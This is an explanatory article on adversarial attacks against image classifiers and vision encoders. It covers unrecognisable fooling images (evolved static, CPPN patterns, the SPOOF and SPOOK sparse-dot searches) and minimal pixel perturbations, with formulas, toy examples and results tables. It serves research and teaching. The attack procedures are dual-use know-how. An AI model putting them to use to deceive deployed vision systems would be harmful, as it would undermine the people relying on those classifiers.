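# Unrecognisable images and minimal perturbations: two ways to fool an image classifier

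## What are the two kinds of adversarial image?

An adversarial image is one built to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. There are two opposite ways to build an adversarial image. An attacker can produce static or an abstract pattern in which a person recognises nothing, but which the classifier labels as a familiar object with near certainty. Or the attacker can alter the pixels of an ordinary photograph by amounts too small to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described these small alterations for deep networks. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described the unrecognisable pictures and named them fooling images.

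### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually rescale so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes from the list x one raw score for each class. These scores, Z(x), are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities:

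Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The label C(x) is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the label is "cat". Raising the cat logit to 6 increases the confidence to 99%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities must also sum to one, so a three-class classifier divides all the probability among its three classes even when the picture shows none of them. High confidence therefore means only that one logit is well above the others, which can happen even when the picture doesn't look like the labelled class.

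We can think of each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two highest logits tie.

An attacker can find a way across a boundary by using the gradient of a score with respect to the input. This gradient lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, point out that an attacker runs the same computation but updates the image instead.

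Most of the experiments use one of three datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet (2012 competition set) | Colour photographs | Varies; Nguyen and colleagues used 227 × 227 crops | 154,587 for such a crop | 1,000 |

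MNIST has 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in all. The ImageNet competition set has 1.3 million. (The figure of 14 million that some surveys give belongs to the full ImageNet collection, which has far more than 1,000 classes.)

### Two search problems

A fooling image for a class t comes out of this problem:

maximise Fₜ(x) over all images x with pixel values in [0, 1]

A fooling image does not start from an original photograph, and there is no limit on its distance from one. Papernot and colleagues make the same point by saying that a fooling image has no source class. In their digit example, an attacker making a fooling image creates speckles that the network labels as a digit, while an attacker making the other kind of image adds a few speckles to an existing digit so that the network labels it as a different digit.

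A minimal perturbation solves a different problem, for a given photograph x that the classifier labels correctly:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to C(x + r) ≠ C(x), with x + r still in [0, 1]

Here r is the change to the pixels and ‖r‖ is its size. Szegedy and colleagues used a version that also fixes which wrong label the altered image must receive. The problem is non-convex for a neural network, so they could solve it only approximately. The size of any perturbation that an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum.

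Neither formula includes any measure of what a human viewer would see. The search in the first could arrive at a recognisable picture of a lion, and the smallest change that satisfies the second could be visible. Experiments found that the images were unrecognisable in the first case and the changes imperceptible in the second. The unrecognisable images weren't inevitable, since one of the image encodings that Nguyen and colleagues used had produced recognisable objects on a website where people selected the images.

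A related method, the norm-bounded attack, sets the maximum distance in advance. The attacker chooses a perturbation budget, ε, and looks for any image within that distance of x that the classifier labels wrongly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, defines adversarial examples this way. A norm-bounded attack either succeeds or fails on each image, whereas a minimal perturbation gives a distance. The classifier's robust accuracy for a given attack and budget is the share of test images it still labels correctly under the attack.

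Authors disagree about whether "adversarial example" covers both kinds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the term as any input designed to cause an error, which includes unrecognisable images. Carlini and Wagner require the input to be close to a valid one, so they exclude sounds that a speech recogniser interprets as commands but people hear as nonsense. Their definition would also exclude unrecognisable images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets unrecognisable images aside because inputs that resemble real objects drive most of the research.

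### How large is a change?

The size ‖r‖ depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Some attacks use L0, which counts the pixels that differ.

A toy case shows how much the choice matters. Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and a classifier with two classes, A and B, whose logit for A exceeds its logit for B by

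g(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.4

For this image g is 0.6, so the classifier labels it A with 65% confidence. The gradient of g is (1, −2, 2). Each of the following changes reduces g to exactly zero, the decision boundary, and slightly more of the same change makes the label B.

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.067, +0.133, −0.133) | 3 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| (−0.12, +0.12, −0.12) | 3 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
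| (0, +0.3, 0) | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The change in the top row is the smallest under L2. It alters each pixel in proportion to that pixel's entry in the gradient, and its length is g divided by the length of the gradient, or 0.6/3. The change in the middle row is the smallest under L∞. It moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's gradient entry. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) turned this rule into the fast gradient sign method, an attack on real networks with the step fixed at ε. The change in the bottom row alters a single pixel by a large amount.

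An attacker who wants a fooling image for class A doesn't have to stay close to a photograph, so the best choice is (1, 0, 1). There g is 2.6 and the classifier's confidence is 93%, which is higher than for the original image.

Norms reported in different papers can't always be compared directly. A change of 0.1 to every pixel value has an L∞ norm of 0.1 on any dataset, but its L2 norm grows with the number of values, from 2.8 on MNIST to 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on a 227 × 227 ImageNet crop. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which removes this growth and makes their distortions look far smaller than the L2 norms in later work.

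Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric, including these norms, perfectly tracks what people notice. For example, hardly anyone will notice if a detailed photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but the L2 norm of the change can be large.

### False positives and false negatives

Put side by side, the two kinds of image produce opposite mismatches between viewer and classifier:

| Image | What a person sees | What the classifier reports |
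|---|---|---|
| Evolved against an MNIST network (Nguyen and colleagues) | Speckle | A digit, 99.99% confidence |
| Evolved against an ImageNet network (Nguyen and colleagues) | Television static | A familiar object such as a motorcycle, 99% confidence or more |
| Altered photograph (Szegedy and colleagues) | A vehicle | Ostrich |
| Altered photograph (Goodfellow and colleagues) | A panda | Gibbon, with high confidence |

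(The static is a best case. Pixel-by-pixel evolution reached 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.)

Surveys describe this contrast with two terms from detection systems, false positive and false negative. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) explains them with an intrusion detector, where a false positive is an alarm with no intruder and a false negative is an intruder who sets off no alarm. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, apply the terms to images. A fooling image is a false positive because the classifier reports an object where there is none. A perturbed photograph is a false negative because the classifier misses an object that anyone can see. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the same terms to a self-driving car's image classifier.

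The terms "false positive" and "false negative" fit less neatly with many classes than with two. When a classifier labels a perturbed photograph of a lion "library", it misses the lion but also reports a library that isn't there. Surveys call this a false negative because they treat the photograph's true class as the thing to detect. A fooling image has no true class to miss, so it can only be a false positive.

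Not everyone uses the terms in the same way. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) uses "Type I", the statistical term for a false positive, only for an attack that significantly changes an image in features the classifier ignores. The altered image can be recognisable.

Research has focused mostly on false negatives. Yuan and colleagues' overview table lists seventeen works on false negatives and only one, by Nguyen and colleagues, on false positives. Security concerns may partly explain this imbalance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of malware detection, where defenders worry about malicious programs that pass as benign and may not care at all about the reverse.

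### Three things called "noise"

The word "noise" turns up throughout this literature for three different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

"Noise" can mean the starting image of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues began their pixel-by-pixel search from uniform random values, and Goodfellow and colleagues made fooling images by drawing a random Gaussian sample and taking one gradient step from it. Both attacks start from a random image but then change it in a directed way. The starting image doesn't have to be noise. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) began from a blank canvas and fooled a vision transformer, a newer type of network than those of 2014, by changing no more than about 2% of the pixels.

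People also call a computed perturbation "noise" because of how it looks. Szegedy and colleagues magnified the difference between a photograph and its altered copy tenfold to make it visible, and the result had no obvious meaning to a viewer. But they correctly describe these perturbations as non-random, because each comes from an optimisation against a particular network and photograph.

The remaining use is noise as a control, where random changes show how much of an attack's effect comes from the size of the change alone. In the toy case above, a change of (+0.12, +0.12, +0.12) has the same L2 and L∞ norms as the change in the middle row of the table, but it raises g from 0.6 to 0.72, so the label does not change. Of the eight ways to assign plus and minus signs to three steps of 0.12, only one reaches the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues made a similar comparison on MNIST, using a network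 with two hidden layers of 100 units. Computed perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 produced errors on every image, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced none, even though the noise was larger. A matched noise control scales the random change to the same norm as the perturbation.

### Access, targets and transfer

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and the weights, so they can compute gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits images and sees only the output, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the label. Papernot and colleagues distinguish finer grades of access, down to an attacker who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs.

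A black-box attacker who can see the classifier's output probabilities can still estimate the gradient by slightly brightening one pixel value, slightly darkening it, and comparing the two outputs. This takes two queries per value, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and about 309,000 for a 227 × 227 colour crop, so practical attacks of this type sample only some of the pixels at each step. The evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues needs only the confidence scores, not the gradient. Yuan and colleagues list it as white-box, which seems wrong for the evolutionary version but fits the gradient-based variant in Nguyen's paper.

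A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The difference is large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, as Wiyatno and colleagues observe. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest and a random one. It is also harder to produce a fooling image for a chosen class than to find an input that the network confidently assigns to some class, as Goodfellow and colleagues note.

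An image made to fool one network often fools another, which is called transfer. This gives a black-box attacker another way in: train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting images to the real target. Success rates vary widely. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images made against a heavily regularised linear classifier caused a 47% error rate on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, while images made against a 100-unit network caused only 6.6% on the same target. The linear classifier's images were more than twice as distorted (0.14 against 0.058), which probably explains some of the difference. Fooling images also transfer unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues evolved some that two networks both labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, and others that scored high only on the network used to guide the search.

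## How are unrecognisable images made?

In most methods for making a fooling image, a program repeatedly changes the image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class has risen. The methods differ in how they store the image, what changes they try and how many queries they make, and these choices matter. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search with two ways of storing an image, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59% with one and 88.11% with the other.

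The ImageNet classifier was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 whose top label was correct for 57.4% of test photographs. The classifier for handwritten digits was LeNet, a much smaller network with an error rate of 0.94%.

### One champion per class

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes random changes to copies of them, and retains the better ones. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which stores the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. At each step, the program picks a stored image at random, mutates a copy and runs the network on it. The network returns a confidence for every class, and the copy replaces the stored image for any class where its confidence is higher.

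Suppose the champion for "starfish" has a confidence of 40%. If a mutated copy of the "baseball" champion scores 45% for starfish, it becomes the new starfish champion. A single query therefore tests an image against all 1,000 classes, and champions of different classes can share an ancestor. The shared ancestry is visible in the results. Within one run, three kinds of lizard ended up with similar pictures, as did three kinds of small fluffy dog. Separate runs produced different pictures for the same classes. Nguyen and colleagues also tried evolving images for one class at a time and write that this made no difference, though they don't show the data.

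### Storing pixels or storing a pattern

The simplest way to store an image is as a list of its pixel values, which Nguyen and colleagues call a direct encoding. Their ImageNet pictures had 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers. Each number started at a random value and had a 10% chance of changing in each mutation, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations. The encoding doesn't tie neighbouring pixels together, so the results look like static.

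The alternative is to store a formula that draws the picture. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes the coordinates (x, y) of a pixel and returns the pixel's colour. The program runs it once for every pixel to draw the image. Its nodes apply functions such as the sine and the Gaussian bell curve, which make the picture regular. If the colour depends on x only through exp(−x²), with x measured from the centre, the left half mirrors the right, because x and −x give the same value. If the colour depends on y only through sin(y), the picture repeats from top to bottom.

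Mutations alter the CPPN's weights, connections and nodes, so a single mutation can change the whole picture. Each CPPN begins with no hidden nodes and gains them over the generations, so the search produces simple pictures before complicated ones.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that this encoding would produce recognisable objects, as it had on Picbreeder, the website where visitors selected the pictures. AlexNet's top label for a recognisable Picbreeder picture was often related to the name its maker had given it. But when the network's confidence replaced the visitors' choices, most of the pictures were unrecognisable.

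### How confident the networks were

The search was very short for digits. With direct encoding, every run reached at least 99.99% confidence for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, and with CPPNs it took only a few. Across 50 runs, the CPPN images that LeNet labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that networks trained on MNIST were easy to fool because the dataset is small, and a network can overfit a small training set. On the far larger ImageNet dataset, direct encoding did much worse. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had reached 99%. But the larger dataset did little to stop CPPN images from fooling the network. Their median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many scored 99.99% or higher.

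Nguyen and colleagues also ran AlexNet on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for comparison with the 88.11% figure. Its median confidence was 86.7% on the photographs it labelled correctly, 33.7% on those it got wrong, and 60.3% overall. AlexNet was typically about as confident about a CPPN image as about a photograph it labelled correctly, so a simple confidence threshold could not separate the two.

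Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, so the network is trained on more images of these animals and may overfit them less. Alternatively, the softmax may keep confidence low when many classes are similar. A pattern that raises the logit for one breed will probably raise the logits for similar breeds too, and if ten breeds tie for the highest logit, none can exceed 10% confidence. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

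Evolving images that fooled several networks at once was harder but still possible. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks with different architectures. After 4,000 generations, 231 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, so each network's confidence in that image was at least 70%.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise the images. They relied on their own judgement that a person who didn't know the target class would not name it, and they concede that many CPPN images contain some features of that class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Some images, such as a chain-link fence and a computer keyboard, are recognisable once a viewer knows the label. "Completely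 unrecognizable", the phrase in their abstract, is therefore too strong for part of the CPPN set, though it fits the static well. The only outside viewers whose opinion they report were the judges of a student art exhibition in Wyoming, who accepted a selection of the images and gave it an award.

### Following the gradient

With access to the weights, an attacker doesn't need random mutations. In their third method, Nguyen and colleagues computed the gradient of the target class's confidence with respect to the pixels and moved the image a small step in that direction, again and again:

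x ← x + η ∇Fₜ(x)

Here η is the step size. They started from the average of the ImageNet images, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%. They show the results for 20 classes, and the images are mostly unrecognisable. Different starting noise leads to different final images for the same class.

This method was already in use for visualising what a network has learned, where it had produced partly recognisable dog faces and fox ears. Those images were more recognisable because the search included regularisation, extra rules that favour smoother or fainter images. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the image by 1% towards the average at each step, the mean confidence dropped slightly, to 98.6%. Adding a blur after each step made some objects easier to recognise, and with the heaviest regularisation many classes never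 reached 99% confidence. A search for high confidence can therefore produce recognisable features, but the attacker has to add a preference for them.

### A few dots on a plain background

The "baseball" image has stitching, so these results could be explained by the network simply responding to a real feature of the class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, tried to rule this out with images that have no such features. Their sparse fooling images consist of a single background colour with a few altered pixels.

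For a linear classifier with two classes, Kumano and colleagues derive the best image of this kind exactly. Each pixel's weight is the amount by which brightening it favours the target class. If the weights add up to more than zero, the attacker paints everything white and blackens the k pixels with the most negative weights. Otherwise the attacker paints everything black and whitens the k pixels with the most positive weights. The three-pixel classifier in the previous section had weights of 1, −2 and 2, which sum to 1, so with k = 1 the attacker starts with white and blackens the second pixel. This produces (1, 0, 1), the image that gave the highest possible confidence there. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, such images exist for networks with one hidden layer and for one kernel method (a classifier that compares an input with stored examples).

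One way to make unrecognisable images that fool deep networks is differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colours. The program makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and the new one replaces an old one if the network's confidence is higher. VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, gave a plain black image a confidence of 62% for "cat", 35% for "frog" and 0% for the other classes. Changing five pixels, about 0.5% of the image, raised the average confidence to 99% for each of the ten classes.

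Not every background worked. Altering even 125 pixels on a blue background left the confidence for car, dog, horse and truck at 0%. Kumano and colleagues attribute this failure to the search, because a gradient-based method with no fixed limit on the number of altered pixels did find blue images that VGG16 labelled "car". Results also depended on the network. With five pixels altered on a black background, a ResNet-50 trained on the same data gave 99% confidence for "plane" but 0% for "car" and "dog".

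Almost all of the five-pixel images that Kumano and colleagues made for an ImageNet ResNet-50 failed, with dogs and cats again among the worst classes. They did find one grey image with ten altered pixels that the network labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence, after 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, or about 30 million queries. The statement by Gupta and colleagues, who later developed SPOOF, that this method produced no successful fooling images on ImageNet is therefore slightly too strong. The failed images had used about 250,000 queries each, five times as many as SPOOF later used per class, so the main obstacle was probably the limit of five pixels, which is 0.01% of a 224 × 224 image.

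Kumano and colleagues argue that people can recognise nothing in these images because of how they are built, which is almost self-evident for a five-pixel image. They checked the 25-pixel and 125-pixel images by eye and saw no remarkable patterns.

### SPOOF: one random change at a time

SPOOF drops both the population and the limit on altered pixels. It has one image per target class and works like this:

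1. Start with a black image, x = 0.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, and draw a new value between 0 and 1.
3. Put the value into the image and query the classifier.
4. Keep the change if confidence in the target class has risen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the query budget is used up, which is 50,000 queries per class for ImageNet.

The three-pixel classifier shows how this can leave most of an image black. Its score for class A was g(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.4, so a black image has g = −0.4 and a confidence of 40%. Suppose the program first tries 0.7 for the third pixel. The confidence rises to 73%, so the program keeps the change. Next it tries 0.5 for the second pixel, but the confidence drops to 50%, so it undoes the change. Then it tries 0.9 for the first pixel, and the confidence rises to 87%. The second pixel will stay black however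 long the search runs, because brightening it always lowers the score.

Gupta and colleagues compared SPOOF with their own re-implementation of the two evolutionary attacks from 2014. Their measures need some care:

- For confidence in the target class, they report the median over the 1,000 classes.
- Fooling-ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of target classes for which the attack succeeds within its query budget. Success evidently doesn't require high confidence, since one attack had a rate of 65.40% with a median confidence of only 25.89%. It probably means that the target became the top label.
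- Pixel change ratio is the share of pixels that differ from the starting image. For a black start, this is the share that are no longer black.
- Queries are the average number of times the attack runs the classifier per target class. For MAP-Elites this is the total number of queries divided by 1,000, since each query tests all the classes.

The table gives the median confidence for each attack, with Fooling-ASR in brackets. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network from the mid-2010s, and ViT-B/16 is the vision transformer mentioned in the previous section.

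| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% (93.44%) | 51.62% (87.00%) | 79.48% (93.94%) |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% (98.72%) | 81.82% (97.12%) | 92.41% (99.68%) |
| Direct encoding, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% (65.40%) | 28.67% (81.34%) | 95.08% (100%) |
| Direct encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% (99.14%) | 79.51% (96.44%) | 99.49% (100%) |
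| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% (89.12%) | 98.02% (96.04%) | 99.61% (100%) |
| Pixel change ratio, SPOOF only | | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

The pixel change ratio for the evolutionary attacks is 100%, because they replace the whole image.

SPOOF's clearest advantage is sparsity. It reached a median confidence of at least 96% on all three networks while leaving more than 96% of the pixels black. It is also faster, taking 12 minutes to attack all 1,000 classes on AlexNet with Nvidia H200 graphics processors, compared with almost two hours for the extended direct encoding and 74 hours for the extended CPPN search.

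It is less clear that SPOOF needs fewer queries, although Gupta and colleagues emphasise its efficiency. On ViT-B/16, SPOOF needed 13,700 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 95%, while direct encoding with the 2014 settings reached 95.08% with 8,000. SPOOF also worked poorly on some classes, which the medians do not show. Its mean confidence was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, far below the medians, and on AlexNet it failed for about one class in nine. The mean was almost the same as the median only on ViT-B/16, where it was 99.41%.

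On digits, SPOOF again needed few queries but changed a larger share of the image. It reached 99.68% confidence on LeNet with about an eighth of the queries that the evolutionary attacks used, and it altered 21.08% of the pixels.

Gupta and colleagues also tried other starting images. Black worked best, white was somewhat slower, and random pixels worked worst. They write that ResNet-50 "exhibits strong resistance" when SPOOF starts from black, but this contradicts their median of 98.02%. The remark would make sense for random starting pixels, where they elsewhere call ResNet-50 the most resistant of the three.

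They did not test whether people could recognise the images either, and call them unrecognisable based on how they look. This judgement is easier to accept here than for CPPN images, because the black images with scattered coloured dots contain no stitching or buttons.

### What a larger budget changed

A large enough evolutionary search can produce static that a network trained on ImageNet classifies with high confidence, although results from 2014 suggested that this was rare and that high confidence required some kind of pattern. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the low median confidence for direct encoding, getting 25.89% with the original settings. When they increased the population from 400 to 1,000 and the number of generations from 20,000 to 50,000, the median on AlexNet rose to 99.91%, slightly higher than the CPPN search achieved with the same number of queries.

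So the low confidence scores in 2014 were mostly due to the search rather than AlexNet. Static images that AlexNet would classify with high confidence existed for nearly every class, but the original search stopped before finding them.

The mutation schedule may have contributed. If we take Nguyen and colleagues' description literally, the chance of changing each number halves every 1,000 generations, so after 15,000 generations a mutation changes fewer than one of the 196,608 numbers on average. Many of the later queries would then have been exact copies of images the network had already scored. In that case, a larger population would help by allowing more attempts while the mutations are still large. Gupta and colleagues changed the population and the number of generations together, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered more.

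The networks still differed after the extra queries. Direct encoding's confidence on ResNet-50 rose from 28.67% to 79.51%, well below the other two networks. Static fooled ViT-B/16 with 95.08% confidence even under the 2014 settings. Nguyen and colleagues would probably not have concluded that static is a weak attack on ImageNet classifiers if they had been able to test a vision transformer. But SPOOF reached 98.02% on ResNet-50, so that network's apparent resistance to static doesn't extend to sparse dots on black.

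### From class labels to similarity scores

Many newer vision systems have no fixed list of classes. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP, for example, has one encoder for images and one for text, so it can score how well a caption fits a picture. Unlike softmax outputs, these scores don't have to sum to one, so a blank picture can score low for every caption, and a high score can't be a result of softmax.

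*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same search to two such encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv3. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, released in 2025, learns from images without captions. The search starts from a white image instead of a black one, edits each pixel channel at most once, and keeps an edit if it increases the similarity to a chosen target. It tries 50,000 edits per target on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 pixel channels.

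The attacks used three sets of 1,000 targets. Two were for OpenCLIP. The first consisted of ImageNet prompts of the form "a photo of a …". The second came from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each, and each target was the average embedding of one photograph's captions. The third set was for DINOv3, which can't process text, so the target for each ImageNet class was a prototype, the average embedding of 50 photographs of that class. An attack counts as a top-1 success if the finished image is more similar to its own target than to any of the other 999, which would happen 0.1% of the time by chance.

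| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet prompts | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, blank white image | 0.176 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Mean similarity, SPOOK image | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.537 |
| Mean similarity, real photographs | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.580 |
| Pixel channels edited | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Top-1 success | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Top-5 success | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
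| Top-1, same number of random edits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Top-1, starting from black | 35.3% | 19.6% | 69.4% |
| Top-1, starting from random pixels | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

An edit of 0.29% changes roughly 440 of the 150,528 channels. With that many coloured specks on white, the average SPOOK image matched its ImageNet prompt better than the average real photograph did. For DINOv3, the real photographs have the higher mean, but the SPOOK images have the higher median (0.637 against 0.610), because low scores on a minority of targets reduced the SPOOK mean.

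The random edits are the most important control. For each target, Gupta and colleagues edited the same number of channels as in the SPOOK image but chose the places and values at random. The success rate fell to chance in all three settings. On OpenCLIP, the random specks lowered the similarity to the ImageNet prompt from 0.176 for blank white to 0.138. The effect therefore depends on which specks the search keeps, rather than on the mere presence of specks on white.

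The starting image mattered much more for SPOOK than for SPOOF. Starting from a black image still gave partial success, but starting from random pixels gave almost none. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the accepted edits make up nearly all of the content on a plain canvas, while dense noise obscures them. This fits their results, since the search found only a few dozen useful edits on a noisy canvas. But noise doesn't always prevent fooling, because the direct encoding of 2014 also starts from random pixels and fools classifiers with a large enough budget. That search can change thousands of numbers in one mutation, whereas SPOOK changes one.

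Top-1 success on OpenCLIP with ImageNet fell from 94.1% to 27.8% when the target was an image embedding instead of a text prompt. On DINOv3, success fell as model size increased, from 96.5% for the small version to 85.8% for the medium one and 72.5% for the large one. Three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger encoders are easier to fool.

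Gupta and colleagues call their success measure "retrieval", which can mislead. They rank 1,000 targets for one image, which is close to ordinary classification, whereas an image search engine ranks many images for one query. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, tested the search-engine case with a single image optimised for 25 ImageNet class names at once. It outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. They also made more natural-looking versions, but leave readers to judge how noticeable the artefacts are.

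### Are the specks a faint picture?

A sceptic might still say that the specks form a crude version of the target, too faint for people but not for the encoder. Gupta and colleagues tested this by blending images pixel by pixel. They moved in small steps from blank white to the SPOOK image, and then from the SPOOK image to a real photograph of the target. A blend has the form

(1 − α) · SPOOK image + α · photograph

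with α going from 0 to 1. If the specks were a weak version of the photograph, the similarity should stay high along the way. It did rise from blank white to the SPOOK image, but it then dropped sharply as the photograph came in, and recovered only when the photograph dominated. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the specks and the photograph reach the same target by different routes.

The result counts against the faint-picture idea, but the drop may have a simpler cause. Blending dims the specks and puts a busy background behind them, and the experiments with random canvases had already shown that a busy background can ruin the attack. Blending with almost any photograph might cause a similar drop. A blend with a photograph of an unrelated object would have been a useful comparison, but Gupta and colleagues don't report one.

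Other small alterations also make the images much less effective. On a sample of 64 ImageNet prompts, saving the SPOOK images as JPEG files at quality 75 reduced top-1 success on OpenCLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping them to the central 90% reduced it to 4.7%. On DINOv3, the same JPEG compression reduced success from 82.8% to zero. The images also rarely work on an encoder other than the one that guided the search.

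Gupta and colleagues did not test people on the SPOOK images, but they describe the images as easy for a person to flag as artificial. An attacker would therefore need a system that processes uploads without human review, uses the same encoder as the attacker, and does not compress or crop the files.

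## How are the smallest label-changing perturbations found?

A minimal perturbation is the smallest one that changes the label. The label jumps from one class to another, so it has no gradient for a search to follow. Attacks therefore use a smooth quantity, such as the network's loss or the gap between two logits. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimise the distance from the original image. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are norm-bounded attacks, which try to increase the loss as much as possible while keeping the perturbation's size within a budget ε.

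### Putting a price on distance

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label t in advance. To make the minimisation solvable, they replaced the condition C(x + r) = t with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), with x + r in [0, 1]

The loss is typically the cross-entropy, −log Fₜ(x + r), which is 6.9 when the network gives t a probability of 0.1%, 2.3 at 10% and zero at 100%. The constant c sets how heavily distance from the original photograph is penalised. If c is high, the best solution leaves the photograph almost unchanged and the label stays the same, while if c is close to zero, the search moves far past the boundary to raise the probability of t. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the one at which the label only just becomes t. They describe this as finding the minimum c, which seems to be a slip, since a smaller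 c allows a larger perturbation and they need the largest c that still changes the label.

For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from its last few gradients. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because the problem is non-convex, the search may stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

The attack worked on every image they tried. They picked 64 photographs at random and made AlexNet label them all "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. MNIST digits needed far more distortion, from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 steps. The linear classifier that took the most distortion to fool also got 20% of the unaltered test digits wrong.

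### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier needs no search at all. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the margin by which the correct class leads, where w lists the weight of each pixel. As with the three-pixel classifier in the first section, the shortest L2 route to the boundary runs straight along w:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂², with length f(x) / ‖w‖₂

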